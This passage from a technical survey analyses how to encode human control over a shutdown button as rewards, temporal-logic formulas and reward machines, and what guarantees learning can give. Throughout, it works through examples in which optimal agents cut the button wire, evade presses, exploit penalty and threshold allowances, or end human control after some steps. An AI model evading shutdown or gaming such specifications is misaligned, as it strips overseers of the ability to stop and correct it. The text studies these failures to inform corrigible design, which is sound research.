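The paper's main result, Theorem 12, is that a reward machine with enough memory can turn any omega-regular objective into rewards, so that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective. We can construct this machine knowing only the environment's states, actions and labels. The construction is easiest to follow if we also know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are.

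With probability 1, an agent in the product eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. The objective holds if that set meets the automaton's acceptance condition. Giving a reward of 1 in every set of states where the agent could settle and succeed does not work for G F c. An agent can succeed by moving back and forth between Working and Disconnected forever, so both states would give a reward of 1. An agent that stayed in Disconnected would then get an average reward of 1 without ever reconnecting the button.

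The construction instead fixes one action for each state in such a set, chosen so that an agent following them keeps returning to every state in the set. The machine gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent follows these actions, and 0 from the first deviation onward.

This can deny reward to an agent that obeys the button. Under G F c, an agent that starts in Working and wants to keep returning there must cut the wire after a press and mend it afterwards, because complying leads to Off, which it cannot leave. The fixed action in Pressed is therefore to cut the wire. An obedient agent satisfies G F c with certainty, but complying deviates from the fixed action, so the agent ends with an average reward of 0. The theorem still holds, since it guarantees only that policies with the highest reward satisfy the formula as well as possible, not that the machine rewards every policy that does so.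 This cannot happen with the simpler machine for G c, because each policy's average reward equals its probability of success.

The general construction drops the assumption that we know which transitions are possible. The machine records every transition seen so far, works out the fixed actions from that record, and resumes giving reward whenever the agent makes a new transition. In this version the obedient agent does earn an average of 1, because its shutdown is a new transition and it then waits in Off forever. But the machine grows exponentially in general, whereas the version for known transitions is no larger than the automaton. The product for G c has only 14 possible transitions, but they form 16,384 possible records.

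### Reaching the optimum without knowing when

A translation to average rewards helps only if an agent can learn to maximise them. Earlier convergence proofs relied on assumptions about the environment, often that the agent can get from any state to any other. The product for G c breaks this assumption because no transition leads from violated back to clean.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that needs no such assumption. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with

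- discount factor 1 − 1/k,
- permitted error 1/k, and
- permitted probability of failure 1/k².

Algorithms with these guarantees already exist for discounted rewards. The proof uses two facts. First, the permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Second, in any finite MDP, some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and that policy also has the best long-run average. A policy with a worse average loses a fixed amount per step. Its total loss in round k is roughly proportional to k, while the permitted error shrinks, so the algorithm eventually rejects every such policy and returns only optimal ones (Theorem 16). Running it on the product gives the same result for reward machines, and hence for LTL and all omega-regular objectives (Theorem 18).

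The algorithm does not need to know the threshold because its discount factor eventually passes it. In the example with the two wires, if wire B breaks with probability one in a million per step, the discount factor becomes high enough only after about 10,100 rounds, each of which is a complete learning problem. Until then the algorithm may keep choosing the wire that is certain to fail, and its output does not show when the threshold has been passed. No algorithm can put a general bound on the wait, because of the limits on learning from finite experience.

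Kazemi and colleagues instead let an agent learn in a single run without resets. They restrict the formulas to those whose truth never depends on how a trajectory begins, such as G F c and F G c. This excludes G c, which a single bad step at the start makes permanently false. Their guarantee also requires an environment in which the agent can, roughly, always get back to where it was. The button example fails this condition too, because the agent can never leave Off. The method is designed for systems that run forever, so it fits poorly with a requirement to shut down.

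### Deadlines and measurements

So far, every machine has depended on a labelling function that determines when c is true. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines replace labels with conditions on the environment's numerical state, such as "the current in the stop circuit is above 4 milliamps", so they work with standard simulators, which don't supply labels. Somebody still has to decide that a current above 4 milliamps means that humans are in control. Krug and Neider also have an algorithm that infers the machine from observed rewards, but the environment must already give the right rewards.

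Signal temporal logic adds real-time deadlines to such conditions. For example, G(¬c → F₍₀,₂₎ c), with the bounds in seconds, means that whenever humans lose control, they regain it in under two seconds. An ordinary reward machine can count steps, but in many physical systems the time between steps varies. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) therefore gives the machine a list of running clocks, with a new entry for each deadline it has to track.

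They tested it on five simulated control tasks, including a cart balancing a pole and several robot arms. A measured position had to reach one region and then another without leaving a safe range, and had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Their agents learned to meet these requirements in nearly every run. Agents that received a record of past observations, or used a neural network with its own memory, did much worse once the task included the deadline.

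The guarantee is weaker than for LTL. An agent that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but a lower return gives only a lower bound on that probability. The experiments used a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two used in the theory. The list of clocks also has a fixed capacity, which was 50 entries in the tests. When the list is full, the machine treats any further deadline as already missed.

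Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use signal temporal logic to define the labels. A label can then depend on recent history and on a margin, for example "the stop circuit has stayed at least half a volt above its minimum for the past second". This is a stricter test of whether a button works than a reading at one instant. Their framework also runs several reward machines side by side and adds up their rewards with fixed weights. A designer could use one machine for human control and another for output, but would then have to decide how much output would make up for a loss of control.

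## Ranking policies and weighing control against the task

Adding rewards for control and for output gives every policy a score, including policies that nobody would choose. The order of those scores matters because training often stops short of the best policy. Skalse and Abate give a second reason to look at the whole ranking. If a reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, asking whether a suitable reward exists would be almost pointless, because one nearly always would. Shah's construction supplies such a reward for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

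Such a reward can rank imperfect policies badly. Suppose that in the button example the agent gets 1 for each step in which it keeps working, complies with a press or waits in Off, and 0 for any other step. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the obedient agent earns the maximum of 100. One flawed agent cuts the wire at every press, mends it at the next step and never shuts down. Another obeys every press, but at one working step in twenty it cuts the wire and then mends it. The first earns about 98.1 and the second 95. If training finds only these two policies, it keeps the first, even though nobody can shut that agent down.

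David Abel and colleagues proposed an intermediate test, which requires a formalism only to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Subramani and colleagues prefer full rankings because a two-way split discards the order within each group. But a formalism can fail the full-ranking test just because it cannot express a ranking that no designer would want.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

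Subramani and colleagues apply this test to 17 ways of stating an objective. The list includes ordinary rewards, LTL and reward machines, but also arbitrary functions that assign a number to every trajectory or to every policy. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every finite environment. They settle the question for all 289 ordered pairs. Some of the rankings that separate the formalisms are simple:

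| Formalism | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discounted rewards | Policies that act differently in two states tie for first; policies that act alike in both tie for last |
| LTL | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in an environment without chance |
| Reward machines with discounting | A policy that never risks control comes first; all policies that risk it tie, however small the risk |
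| Long-run average rewards | One policy beats another that differs from it only at the start |
| Any function from trajectories to numbers | Policies that reach some probability of success tie, however far they exceed it |

The proof for LTL uses one state and three actions, all leading back to that state. Three policies each repeat one of the actions forever. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 put the policies in order, but an LTL formula is either true or false on each of the three trajectories, so at least two policies tie. The button example has the same problem if nobody ever presses the button. An agent can leave the wire alone, keep cutting and mending it, or cut it for good, and no LTL formula can rank these three behaviors in that order from best to worst. Robust LTL, which is not among the 17, can rank all three because it has five truth values. Ordinary LTL can also produce more than two levels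 when chance is involved, because policies can then satisfy a formula with different probabilities.

For the first row of the table, Subramani and colleagues adapt an example from Abel and colleagues called XOR, after the logical operation "one or the other, but not both". We can restate it with a stop key. An agent alternates between day and night shifts, starting on either with equal probability, and on each shift it gives the key to operator 1 or operator 2. The designers want different operators to have the key by day and by night, but don't mind which operator has which shift. No ordinary reward R produces this ranking:

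- Operator 1 by day and 2 by night must beat operator 1 on both shifts, so R(night, 2) > R(night, 1).
- Operator 2 by day and 1 by night must beat operator 2 on both shifts, so R(night, 1) > R(night, 2).

These two conditions contradict each other. A reward machine avoids the contradiction by recording who last had the key and giving a reward of 1 whenever it goes to the other operator. LTL can also express the task, as G(k₁ → X k₂) ∧ G(k₂ → X k₁), where k₁ means that operator 1 receives the key and k₂ means that operator 2 does.

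LTL and reward machines can therefore each produce rankings that the other cannot. Shao calls reward machines less expressive than LTL, but Shao compares the sets of sequences each formalism can specify, while Subramani and colleagues compare the policy rankings each can produce. A reward machine only ever reads a finite history, so it cannot decide whether something happens infinitely often. It can give many different rewards, which helps it rank policies but does not help it specify sets of sequences. Even on Shao's measure, "less expressive" is slightly too strong, because a two-state machine can check that the button is connected at every second step, whatever happens in between, and no LTL formula can.

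A function from trajectories to numbers can express everything that LTL, reward machines and long-run averages can. This is the utility over histories from the dispute about coherence, and someone still has to specify it. Subramani and colleagues prove that an ordinary discounted total is just as expressive if the designer can apply an arbitrary function f to it. In the button example, we could give each of the eight possible transitions a different whole number from 0 to 7 as its reward and choose a discount factor below 1/8. No two trajectories would then have the same total, so f could assign each one whatever value the designer wants. They acknowledge that this requires unlimited precision. A standard 64-bit number would run out of digits after about 17 steps. They suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms are practical to optimise in general.

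### When control can leak away

The third row of the table matters most for human control. Let control end for good with probability e at each step. If e is 0, the agent satisfies G c with probability 1. If e is positive, control is certain to end sooner or later, so the probability is 0, no matter how small e is. We can compare this with two other scores. One is the probability that control lasts for the first 1,000 steps. The other pays 1 for each controlled step, with the usual discount, and comes to

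1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − e)).

| Chance of losing control per step | G c | Control for 1,000 steps | Discounted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.999 | 99.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.00004 | 50.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | practically 0 | 1.98 |

Control lasts a million steps on average in the second row and two in the last, but G c gives both the same score.

Subramani and colleagues use a two-state version of this leak to show that no discounted reward machine can produce the ranking in the first column. A tiny change in the policy hardly affects what happens early on, and discounting gives later events almost no weight, so the total changes only slightly. The earlier machine for G c matched the formula exactly because it scored policies by their long-run average. Subramani and colleagues treat memory and long-run averages as separate formalisms, and none of the 17 formalisms combines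 them.

The formula G c is right about what happens over infinite time, but that makes it a poor guide for training. No real wire has a failure rate of exactly 0, so every real policy scores 0 on G c and the formula can't rank them. Adding a deadline helps, because the probability of staying "in control for the first 1,000 steps" falls gradually as the failure rate grows. This version is still an LTL formula, but it doesn't cover what happens after the deadline.

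Discounted control has a less obvious fault. An agent that leaves people in control for 500 steps and then deliberately ends their control permanently scores 99.3. An honest agent with a one-in-ten-thousand chance per step of accidentally ending human control, which keeps people in control for 10,000 steps on average, scores 99.0. The planned takeover ranks higher because discounting gives little weight to anything after the first few hundred steps.

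### Putting a price on lost control

The simplest way to combine control with output is to subtract a penalty λ from output for each step the agent spends in Disconnected. The penalty is like the hospital administrator's fixed price per life, but measured in output instead of money. We can calculate how large λ must be.

Write V for the value of being in Working and P for the value of being in Pressed. Consider an agent that works whenever it can and mends the wire one step after cutting it. Then

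V = 1 + 0.99(0.99V + 0.01P),

P = the larger of 0 and 0.99(−λ + 0.99V).

The 0 in the second equation is what the agent gets by complying, since Off produces nothing. The other term is what it gets by cutting the wire, incurring the penalty for one step and going back to work. Evading the press is better when 0.99V exceeds λ. When the two are equal, P is 0, so the first equation gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25. The critical penalty is therefore 0.99 × 50.25 ≈ 49.75, which is the discounted value of going back to work one step later.

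If we also let the agent stay in Disconnected, its best policy depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty per step in Disconnected | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.99 | Cut the wire at once and leave it cut |
| 0.99 to 1.05 | Work until a press, then cut the wire and leave it cut |
| 1.05 to 49.75 | Cut the wire at every press, mend it at the next step and go back to work |
| Above 49.75 | Work until a press, then comply |

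The policy in the third row is optimal for almost the whole range of penalties below the critical value, so raising the penalty from 2 to 40 doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour. Under this policy the agent never obeys a press, but the wire is intact more than 98% of the time. Anyone who judged the penalty by how often people were disconnected would probably conclude that it was working.

The critical penalty also grows with what the agent stands to lose. For an agent that produces w per working step, with discount factor γ and a chance p of a press at each working step, it is

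λ* = γw / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

An agent that is ten times as productive needs a penalty ten times as high. If a designer sets the penalty at 60 for the agent in our example, it complies until its productivity has risen by about 21%, then evades every press. The penalty must also be higher when people press less often, because each shutdown then loses more future work. The agents that people rarely need to stop, and may trust the most, therefore need the highest penalty. With a press at one working step in a thousand, the critical value is 90, or about 500 if the discount factor is also 0.999.

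This problem affects restraining bolts. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a source of reward that a designer adds to an agent. It adjusts the agent's reward according to whether the agent's trajectory follows a set of temporal rules. The agent still learns to maximise a single total, so the adjustment has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by breaking the rules. The calculation for the button suggests why setting the size of the adjustment by trial and error is risky. Trials below the critical value can all look alike, and a value that passes the trials can become too low once the agent improves. If the designer rewards compliance instead of penalising violations, a large enough bonus for shutting down also gives the agent a reason to provoke someone into pressing the button.

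### What a single reward can combine

Skalse and Abate prove a general limit on combining objectives. Give the agent several ordinary rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, and let J₁, …, Jₖ be the expected discounted totals that a policy earns from each. Some rule turns these totals into one ranking of all policies. Their Theorem 1 concerns a fixed environment and discount factor. If any single ordinary reward produces that ranking, then so does a weighted sum

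w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ

with fixed weights. A rule that does not amount to a weighted sum therefore has no equivalent single reward.

Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of several people. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, and both the group and its members maximise expected utility, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In their version, the rewards take the place of the people.

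Two of their corollaries cover the obvious alternatives to a penalty. Strict priority ranks policies by control and uses output only to break exact ties. Corollary 2 shows that no single reward produces this ranking if at least two of the rewards each distinguish between some policies and rank policies neither identically nor in exactly opposite orders. A threshold rule ranks policies that reach a required level of control by output, and policies that fall short by control. Corollary 5 rules out a single reward here too, unless the two rewards already rank policies identically, every policy reaches the threshold, or no policy exceeds it.

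A penalty can't reproduce strict priority because it always trades control against output at a fixed rate. At a penalty of 60, one step of control is worth 60 units of output. If policy A loses 0.001 fewer steps of control than policy B but produces one unit less output, the weighted sum ranks B higher, while strict priority ranks A higher. A penalty of 10,000 would reverse the weighted sum's ranking, but the two rules would still disagree about smaller differences in control.

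These results concern how policies are ranked and don't change which policy is best. In the button example, any penalty above 49.75 gives the same best policy as strict priority, which is to work until the button is pressed and then comply. A large penalty can therefore replace a strict priority if the designer knows how large it has to be and training finds the best policy. Neither condition seems safe to rely on for a capable agent in an unfamiliar environment.

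### Thresholds leave an allowance

With a threshold, the designer doesn't have to decide how much output control is worth. But even a high threshold, such as a discounted control score of at least 99 out of 100, can admit an agent that never obeys. An agent that cuts the wire at every press and mends it one step later scores 99.04.

Tightening the threshold reduces this allowance, and the best policy uses up whatever remains:

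| Required control score | Share of presses the best policy evades | Discounted output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 50.3 |
| 99.9 | 18% | 55.2 |
| 99.5 | 68% | 75.1 |
| 99 | all | 98.1 |

In the middle rows, the agent decides at random whether to obey each press. Only a threshold of 100 rules out evasion completely, and no policy can reach 100 if the wire ever breaks by accident. When every policy falls below the threshold, the rule ranks them by control and ignores output.

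A designer could also put the threshold on a probability, for example by requiring that humans stay in control for the first 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.99, with no credit for doing better. Subramani and colleagues show that some objectives of this form cannot be expressed by any function from trajectories to numbers. Such a function has to value successful trajectories more than the others, so the agent always gains by making success more likely, even above 0.99. A utility over whole histories therefore cannot express every reasonable ranking of policies, even though it seemed able to accommodate any preference about which policy is best.

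### The cost of strict priority

Strict priority for control removes the allowance and needs no weight for trading control against output, so some proposals for corrigible agents use it. But under strict priority, the smallest gain in control outweighs any amount of output.

Suppose that each step the agent spends working carries a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally breaking the wire for good. The agent can guard the wire instead of working, which lowers the chance to one in ten billion. Guarding improves the control score by less than 0.00001 out of 100, but an agent that puts this score strictly first will guard the wire and never do any work. In practice, almost every useful action carries a tiny risk to human control, if only because it uses electricity that the monitoring equipment might need.

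This conflicts with one of the standard axioms of rational choice, continuity, which is part of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility. Take three outcomes, from best to worst:

1. Humans stay in control and the agent produces 100 units.
2. Humans stay in control and the agent produces 99 units.
3. Humans lose control.

Continuity requires that a gamble between the first and third outcomes be better than getting the second for certain, provided the chance of the third is small enough. Under strict priority, technically called a lexicographic ranking, no chance is small enough. Subramani and colleagues point out that in an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, if no utility over trajectories can represent a preference over probability distributions on trajectories, that preference must violate either continuity or a second axiom, independence.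 They ask whether going beyond such utilities gains much if preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Some lexicographic rankings of policies can't be represented even by assigning a real number to each policy.

People accept small risks of losing control whenever they switch on a machine, so I find it hard to see how anyone could act on the view that people should reject continuity for human control in particular.

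Strict priority can fail in the opposite direction if the formula G c comes first instead of a control score. If the wire has a one-in-a-million chance of failing by accident at every step, even while the agent is off, then every policy has probability 0 of satisfying G c. All policies tie on the first objective, and only output distinguishes them. The agent therefore cuts the wire at once, although the same priority would forbid cutting a wire that never failed by accident.

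A learner also has only estimates of each policy's control score. Two estimates are hardly ever exactly equal, so random error would decide most comparisons before output was considered. The natural remedy is to treat scores within a small margin as equal. But like a threshold, this margin allows some loss of control, and an agent that maximises output will use that allowance.

### Control first, output second

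Kazemi and colleagues' method learns under strict priority without a hand-chosen weight. The agent aims first to maximize the probability of satisfying a temporal formula and then, among the policies that do so, to maximize long-run average output. Like their method for a single formula, this one covers G F c but not G c.

They first show that the best policy may need unlimited memory. Their example has two states, and it carries over to the button with G F c, "connected infinitely often", as the formula. Let the agent stay in Disconnected for k steps, mend the wire, and cut it again immediately. Each cycle takes k + 2 steps and produces 2k, so the average output is

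2k / (k + 2).

This average is 1.8 for k = 18 and 1.998 for k = 1,998. No fixed k gives 2, the average for an agent that never reconnects. But an agent that makes each cycle longer than the last averages 2 and still reconnects infinitely often. It satisfies the first objective with certainty and gets the maximum on the second, so its policy ranks as the best even though people regain control less and less often.

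Kazemi and colleagues approximate such policies with a reward machine that has one extra bit of memory:

1. While the bit is 0, the agent earns its ordinary output.
2. At each step, the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β.
3. While the bit is 1, the agent pays a charge at every step, large enough to make even its most productive step worse than the least productive step with the bit at 0.
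4. The bit returns to 0 when the automaton for the formula makes an accepting transition. For G F c, this means that the agent has reconnected the button.

The agent can also reset the bit or the automaton, for a large penalty. These resets ensure that it can always recover from a mistake during learning, which the convergence proof requires.

In effect, the machine lets the agent pursue output most of the time but occasionally tests whether it can still satisfy the formula. With β = 0.01, a test comes after 100 steps on average. Theorem 5.3 covers policies that maximise the machine's average reward and choose each action from the combined state alone. For any margin ε, if β is small enough and the reset cost is large enough, every such policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and comes within ε of the best output. Theorem 5.4 removes the margin by letting β shrink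 towards 0 while the finished policy runs, which makes the gaps between tests ever longer.

In tests on seven small problems, all the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 after about two seconds of training or less. On the two-state problem, the agent reached an average of 0.999, where the best possible was 1. On the other six, the best possible average was 0, and the agent came within 0.004 of it on five and fell short by 0.1 on the sixth.

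The designer no longer has to guess how much output to give up for control, but still has to choose β and the reset cost, and how small β must be depends on the environment. A more serious problem for human control is that the priority protects only what the formula specifies, and G F c allows gaps of any length. In the button example, a designer can give G c strict priority without this method by deleting the action "cut the wire" and letting the agent maximise output with the remaining actions. That works because one action accounts for every violation. Where many useful actions each carry a slight risk to the wire, deleting them all would leave the agent with nothing to do.

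## What a learner can guarantee from finite experience

A promise that training will produce an agent that leaves humans in control can mean that the optimal policy keeps humans in control, that training finds a nearly optimal policy, or that the agent also keeps humans in control during training. The previous two sections were mostly about optimal policies, which depend on transition probabilities that the agent usually has to learn. The agent sees only finitely many steps, and for the objective "humans always stay in control", no fixed number of steps guarantees a nearly optimal policy in every environment.

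### Formulas with a deadline and formulas without one

Researchers usually ask for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer picks a margin ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm takes N steps in the environment and then outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because a learner that doesn't know them could not tell when it had taken enough steps.

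Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trajectory determine whether it satisfies the formula. "The button is connected for the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, but G c is not, because c can hold for a million steps and fail at the next one. G F c, F G c, c W r and the shutdown rule G(p → X o) are not finitary either. In Manna and Pnueli's classification, the finitary formulas are those that are both safety and guarantee properties.

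### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses a pair of environments that a learner cannot tell apart until something rare happens. To restate it for the button, suppose an agent has to service the wire at every step and can choose between two routines, A and B. Usually neither has any effect. In the first environment, A has probability p of sealing the wire so that it can never fail, and B has the same probability of burning it through permanently. In the second environment, these effects are swapped.

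In either environment, an agent that always picks the right routine satisfies G c with probability 1. But for any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1. At some step the routine will have an effect, and whichever routine the agent is using then saves the wire in one environment and destroys it in the other. So if ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of optimal in both.

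A learner that has seen neither outcome has the same evidence in both environments, so in at least one of them it has no more than a 50% chance of choosing a good policy. The chance that N tries reveal nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ. Half of that must not exceed δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| Chance p that a routine has an effect | Chance that 1,000 tries reveal anything | Tries needed for δ = 0.05, at least |
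|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | 230 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 2,302 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 23,025 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 2.3 million |

For any N the designer fixes beforehand, there is a p so small that N is not enough. The bound also holds for a learner that can put the environment into any state and test any action there.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each of these has a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times without determining whether the formula is satisfied. For some formulas, repeating the pattern forever satisfies the formula, but after any number of repetitions some continuation still violates it. For others, repeating the pattern forever violates the formula, but some continuation can still satisfy it. For G c, the pattern is "connected" and the violating continuation is a disconnection. They attach such labels to the states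 of the mirror-image environments, which makes learning the formula as hard as learning which routine seals the wire.

A deadline removes the difficulty because it limits how much a rare event can matter. If the wire only has to last 1,000 steps and p is 0.0001, an agent that always picks the wrong routine still succeeds about 90% of the time. A much rarer effect would barely lower that success rate, and a much more common one would soon show up in training.

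### A weaker theorem from the same year

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm covers all safety properties. Their proof needs only one safety formula on which every algorithm fails, whereas the other theorem rules out PAC learning for each non-finitary formula. They also use a different guarantee, which limits how many bad policies the learner may output as it runs forever and produces a new policy at every step.

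The proof has two places where the agent can stay, one of which leaks with a tiny probability at every step. Suppose an algorithm guarantees at most N bad policies. If the leak is rare enough, the agent will probably learn nothing in the first 2N + 1 steps about which place leaks. Each of the 2N + 1 policies it uses in those steps is good in at most one of the two possible environments. At least N + 1 of them are therefore bad in the same environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

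A tiny error in a learner's model of the environment can completely change a policy's calculated value. In the earlier choice between two wires, wire A satisfied G c with probability 0.99, while wire B was certain to break eventually. Suppose wire B's chance of breaking is one in a million per step. A learner that watches it for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of seeing no break, and may then estimate the probability of a break as zero. It would then prefer B, even though B's true probability of satisfying G c is 0.

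Discounted rewards don't have this sensitivity. Alur and colleagues show that, as a result, no step-by-step translation of safety formulas into discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the rewards are nearly optimal for the formula. Long-run average rewards can express G c exactly, as we saw, so they have no PAC algorithm either.

### Testing fifteen learning methods

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing methods need more samples when the revealing event is rarer. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning algorithms, giving 15 methods. The first task was to reach the good state in an environment like the one with the two routines. They used five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 training lengths from 10 to 100,000 samples. For each combination, they repeated the training until they had a precise estimate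 of how often it produced a policy within 0.1 of the best. The second task was to reach a goal on a grid where some cells trapped the agent permanently and others often left it where it was.

For every method, the chance of learning a good policy rose from near 0 to near 1 with enough samples, but a smaller p required more of them. For 90% reliability, the formula above requires at least 16 samples when p is 0.1 and 1,609 when p is 0.001. The number the methods actually needed also rose steeply as p fell.

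These experiments mainly illustrate the theorem. In both tasks, the agent must eventually reach something, so neither directly tests "always in control". The experiments also show that the methods do learn once they have enough data, but the designer can't know how much is enough because p is unknown. Alur and colleagues similarly observe that, in the wider literature, learning from LTL formulas often works well in practice, possibly because realistic environments have structure that the worst cases lack.

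### Settling for a deadline

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to require control for a fixed period. For any finitary formula, Yang and colleagues build an automaton that reads the required number of steps and gives a reward of 1 if the formula holds. An existing algorithm for tasks of fixed length then provides the PAC guarantee. Its sample bound contains the third and fourth powers of the period's length, so extending the period from 1,000 steps to 10,000 multiplies the bound by at least a thousand.

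A guarantee for short periods weakens when the periods are chained together. Suppose training guarantees that humans keep control through each period of 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.99, provided they have it at the start of the period. The chance that they keep it through a hundred such periods could be as low as 37%. To guarantee 99% over the whole stretch, training would have to establish a failure rate of about one in ten thousand per period.

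Some methods do not fix the margin ε in advance. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm for guarantee properties that runs for a set time, then reports a policy and the ε it can establish for that policy. This avoids overstating the result, but the reported ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy.

### Assuming something about the environment

A designer who knows a little about the environment can keep the original formula. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a quantity called the recurrence time. This is a number of steps T such that, under any memoryless policy in the product, the agent has visited every state in the set it finally settles into twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The agent's behavior over the first T steps is then a good guide to what it will do forever.

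Given T, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action k times, its model of the environment treats that action as leading to certain success.
2. It computes the policy with the best chance of satisfying the formula in this model.
3. It restarts the environment, follows the policy for T steps and updates the counts.
4. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tried action within T steps.

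Because the first step is optimistic, a policy either performs about as well as the model predicts or leads to actions that the learner still needs to try. With high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

Somebody still has to supply T, and Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on the recurrence time that uses only the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability. The bound is very loose. In the button example, the product for G c has seven states and a smallest nonzero transition probability of 0.01. With ε = 0.05, the recurrence time is about 630 steps, but the bound is about five quadrillion.

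For human control, the larger worry is the assumption that everything that can happen has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, then a wire that survives 299 steps probably cannot break, because a breakable one would last that long less than 5% of the time. But the failures that matter most may be the rare ones, and a designer who has never seen one has little basis for saying how rare it could be. Perez and colleagues mention a 2014 algorithm that instead must be given the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. In the example with two routines, this information would already include which one burns the wire.

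A prior is a softer kind of assumption. It assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before any evidence comes in. Suppose a designer considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and then sees n steps without a failure. The probability that the wire survives the next m steps is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Suppose a designer starts out with belief spread evenly over all possible failure rates. After 1,000 steps without a failure, this designer gives the wire a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. The probability of lasting m more steps falls to 0 as m grows, so the designer should assign G c, the claim that the wire never fails, a probability of 0, however long the record. A second designer starts with a 50% belief that the wire can never fail and spreads the rest evenly over the other rates. After the same 1,000 steps, this designer is 99.9% confident that the wire will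 last forever. Both designers have the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from their priors. I would therefore not put much weight on a Bayesian guarantee for G c unless there were independent reason to believe the failure rate is exactly zero.

### Making the distant future count for less

Another option is to change what the formula means. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives every temporal operator in LTL a discount factor λ below 1. A trajectory then gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. "Always c" is worth 1 − λⁿ if humans first lose control at step n, and 1 if they never do. "Eventually c" is worth λⁿ if c first holds at step n.

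Discounted LTL has a PAC algorithm because late events barely affect the value, so the learner only has to do well up to a certain step. With λ = 0.99, nothing that happens after step 459 can change the value by more than 0.01. With λ = 0.9999, the cutoff is about step 46,000.

The loss in meaning is easiest to see in particular trajectories. Here is how the discounted versions of G c and G F c score them when every discount factor is 0.99:

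| What happens to human control | Discounted G c | Discounted G F c |
|---|---|---|
| Never lost | 1 | 1 |
| Lost at step 100 for one step | 0.634 | 0.996 |
| Lost at step 100 for 1,000 steps | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Lost at step 500 for good | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Discounted G c depends only on when humans first lose control, so the agent still has no reason to mend the wire afterwards. Discounted G F c improves on ordinary G F c, which puts no limit on gaps, by rewarding a quick repair. But its value depends on the worst single gap, with later gaps counting for less, so an agent could disconnect people for one step again and again and lose no more than it lost the first time. Under both formulas, a permanent takeover at step 500 lowers the value only slightly, as it does with the discounted control score in the previous section.

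Discounting also allows compromises between requirements that contradict each other. Suppose a designer asks for "humans always in control" and "the task eventually gets done", but the task turns out to be possible only after humans have lost control. In ordinary LTL, no policy can satisfy both, so every policy scores 0 and anyone who checks can at least see the conflict. In discounted LTL, "and" takes the lower of the two values. With λ = 0.99, the best plan is to leave humans in control for about 69 steps, then end their control and finish the task as soon as possible, for a value of about one half.

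If all the operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula exactly into a reward machine. For G c, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step until the first violation and nothing afterwards, for a discounted total of 1 − λⁿ, where n is the number of rewarded steps. With several discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In their example, an agent waits for a random time in one state and then decides how long to stay in the next. The best choice depends on how long it waited, so the agent must be able to count without limit.

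### Values that a program can approximate

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general test for objectives of this kind. An objective passes if, for every margin ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories that agree on the first H steps have values within ε of each other. An objective also passes if a program can approximate its value to any desired precision while reading the trajectory step by step, since the program can read only finitely many steps before giving each approximation.

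G c fails the test. A trajectory that stays connected forever and one that disconnects after H steps are the same for the first H steps, but their values are 1 and 0, however large H is. Reward machines with discounting pass because the rewards after step H shrink towards zero as H grows. Yang and colleagues found no published objective that was learnable but failed the test, although they constructed an artificial one.

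The test also covers the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues, as long as their two discount factors stay fixed. The impossibility result still holds, because a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards may be far from optimal for the formula. Raising the factors makes the rewards match the formula more closely but makes the guarantee less useful. With the factors 0.9999 and 0.99999999 from the earlier table and a margin of 0.01, H can be as large as 460 million steps.

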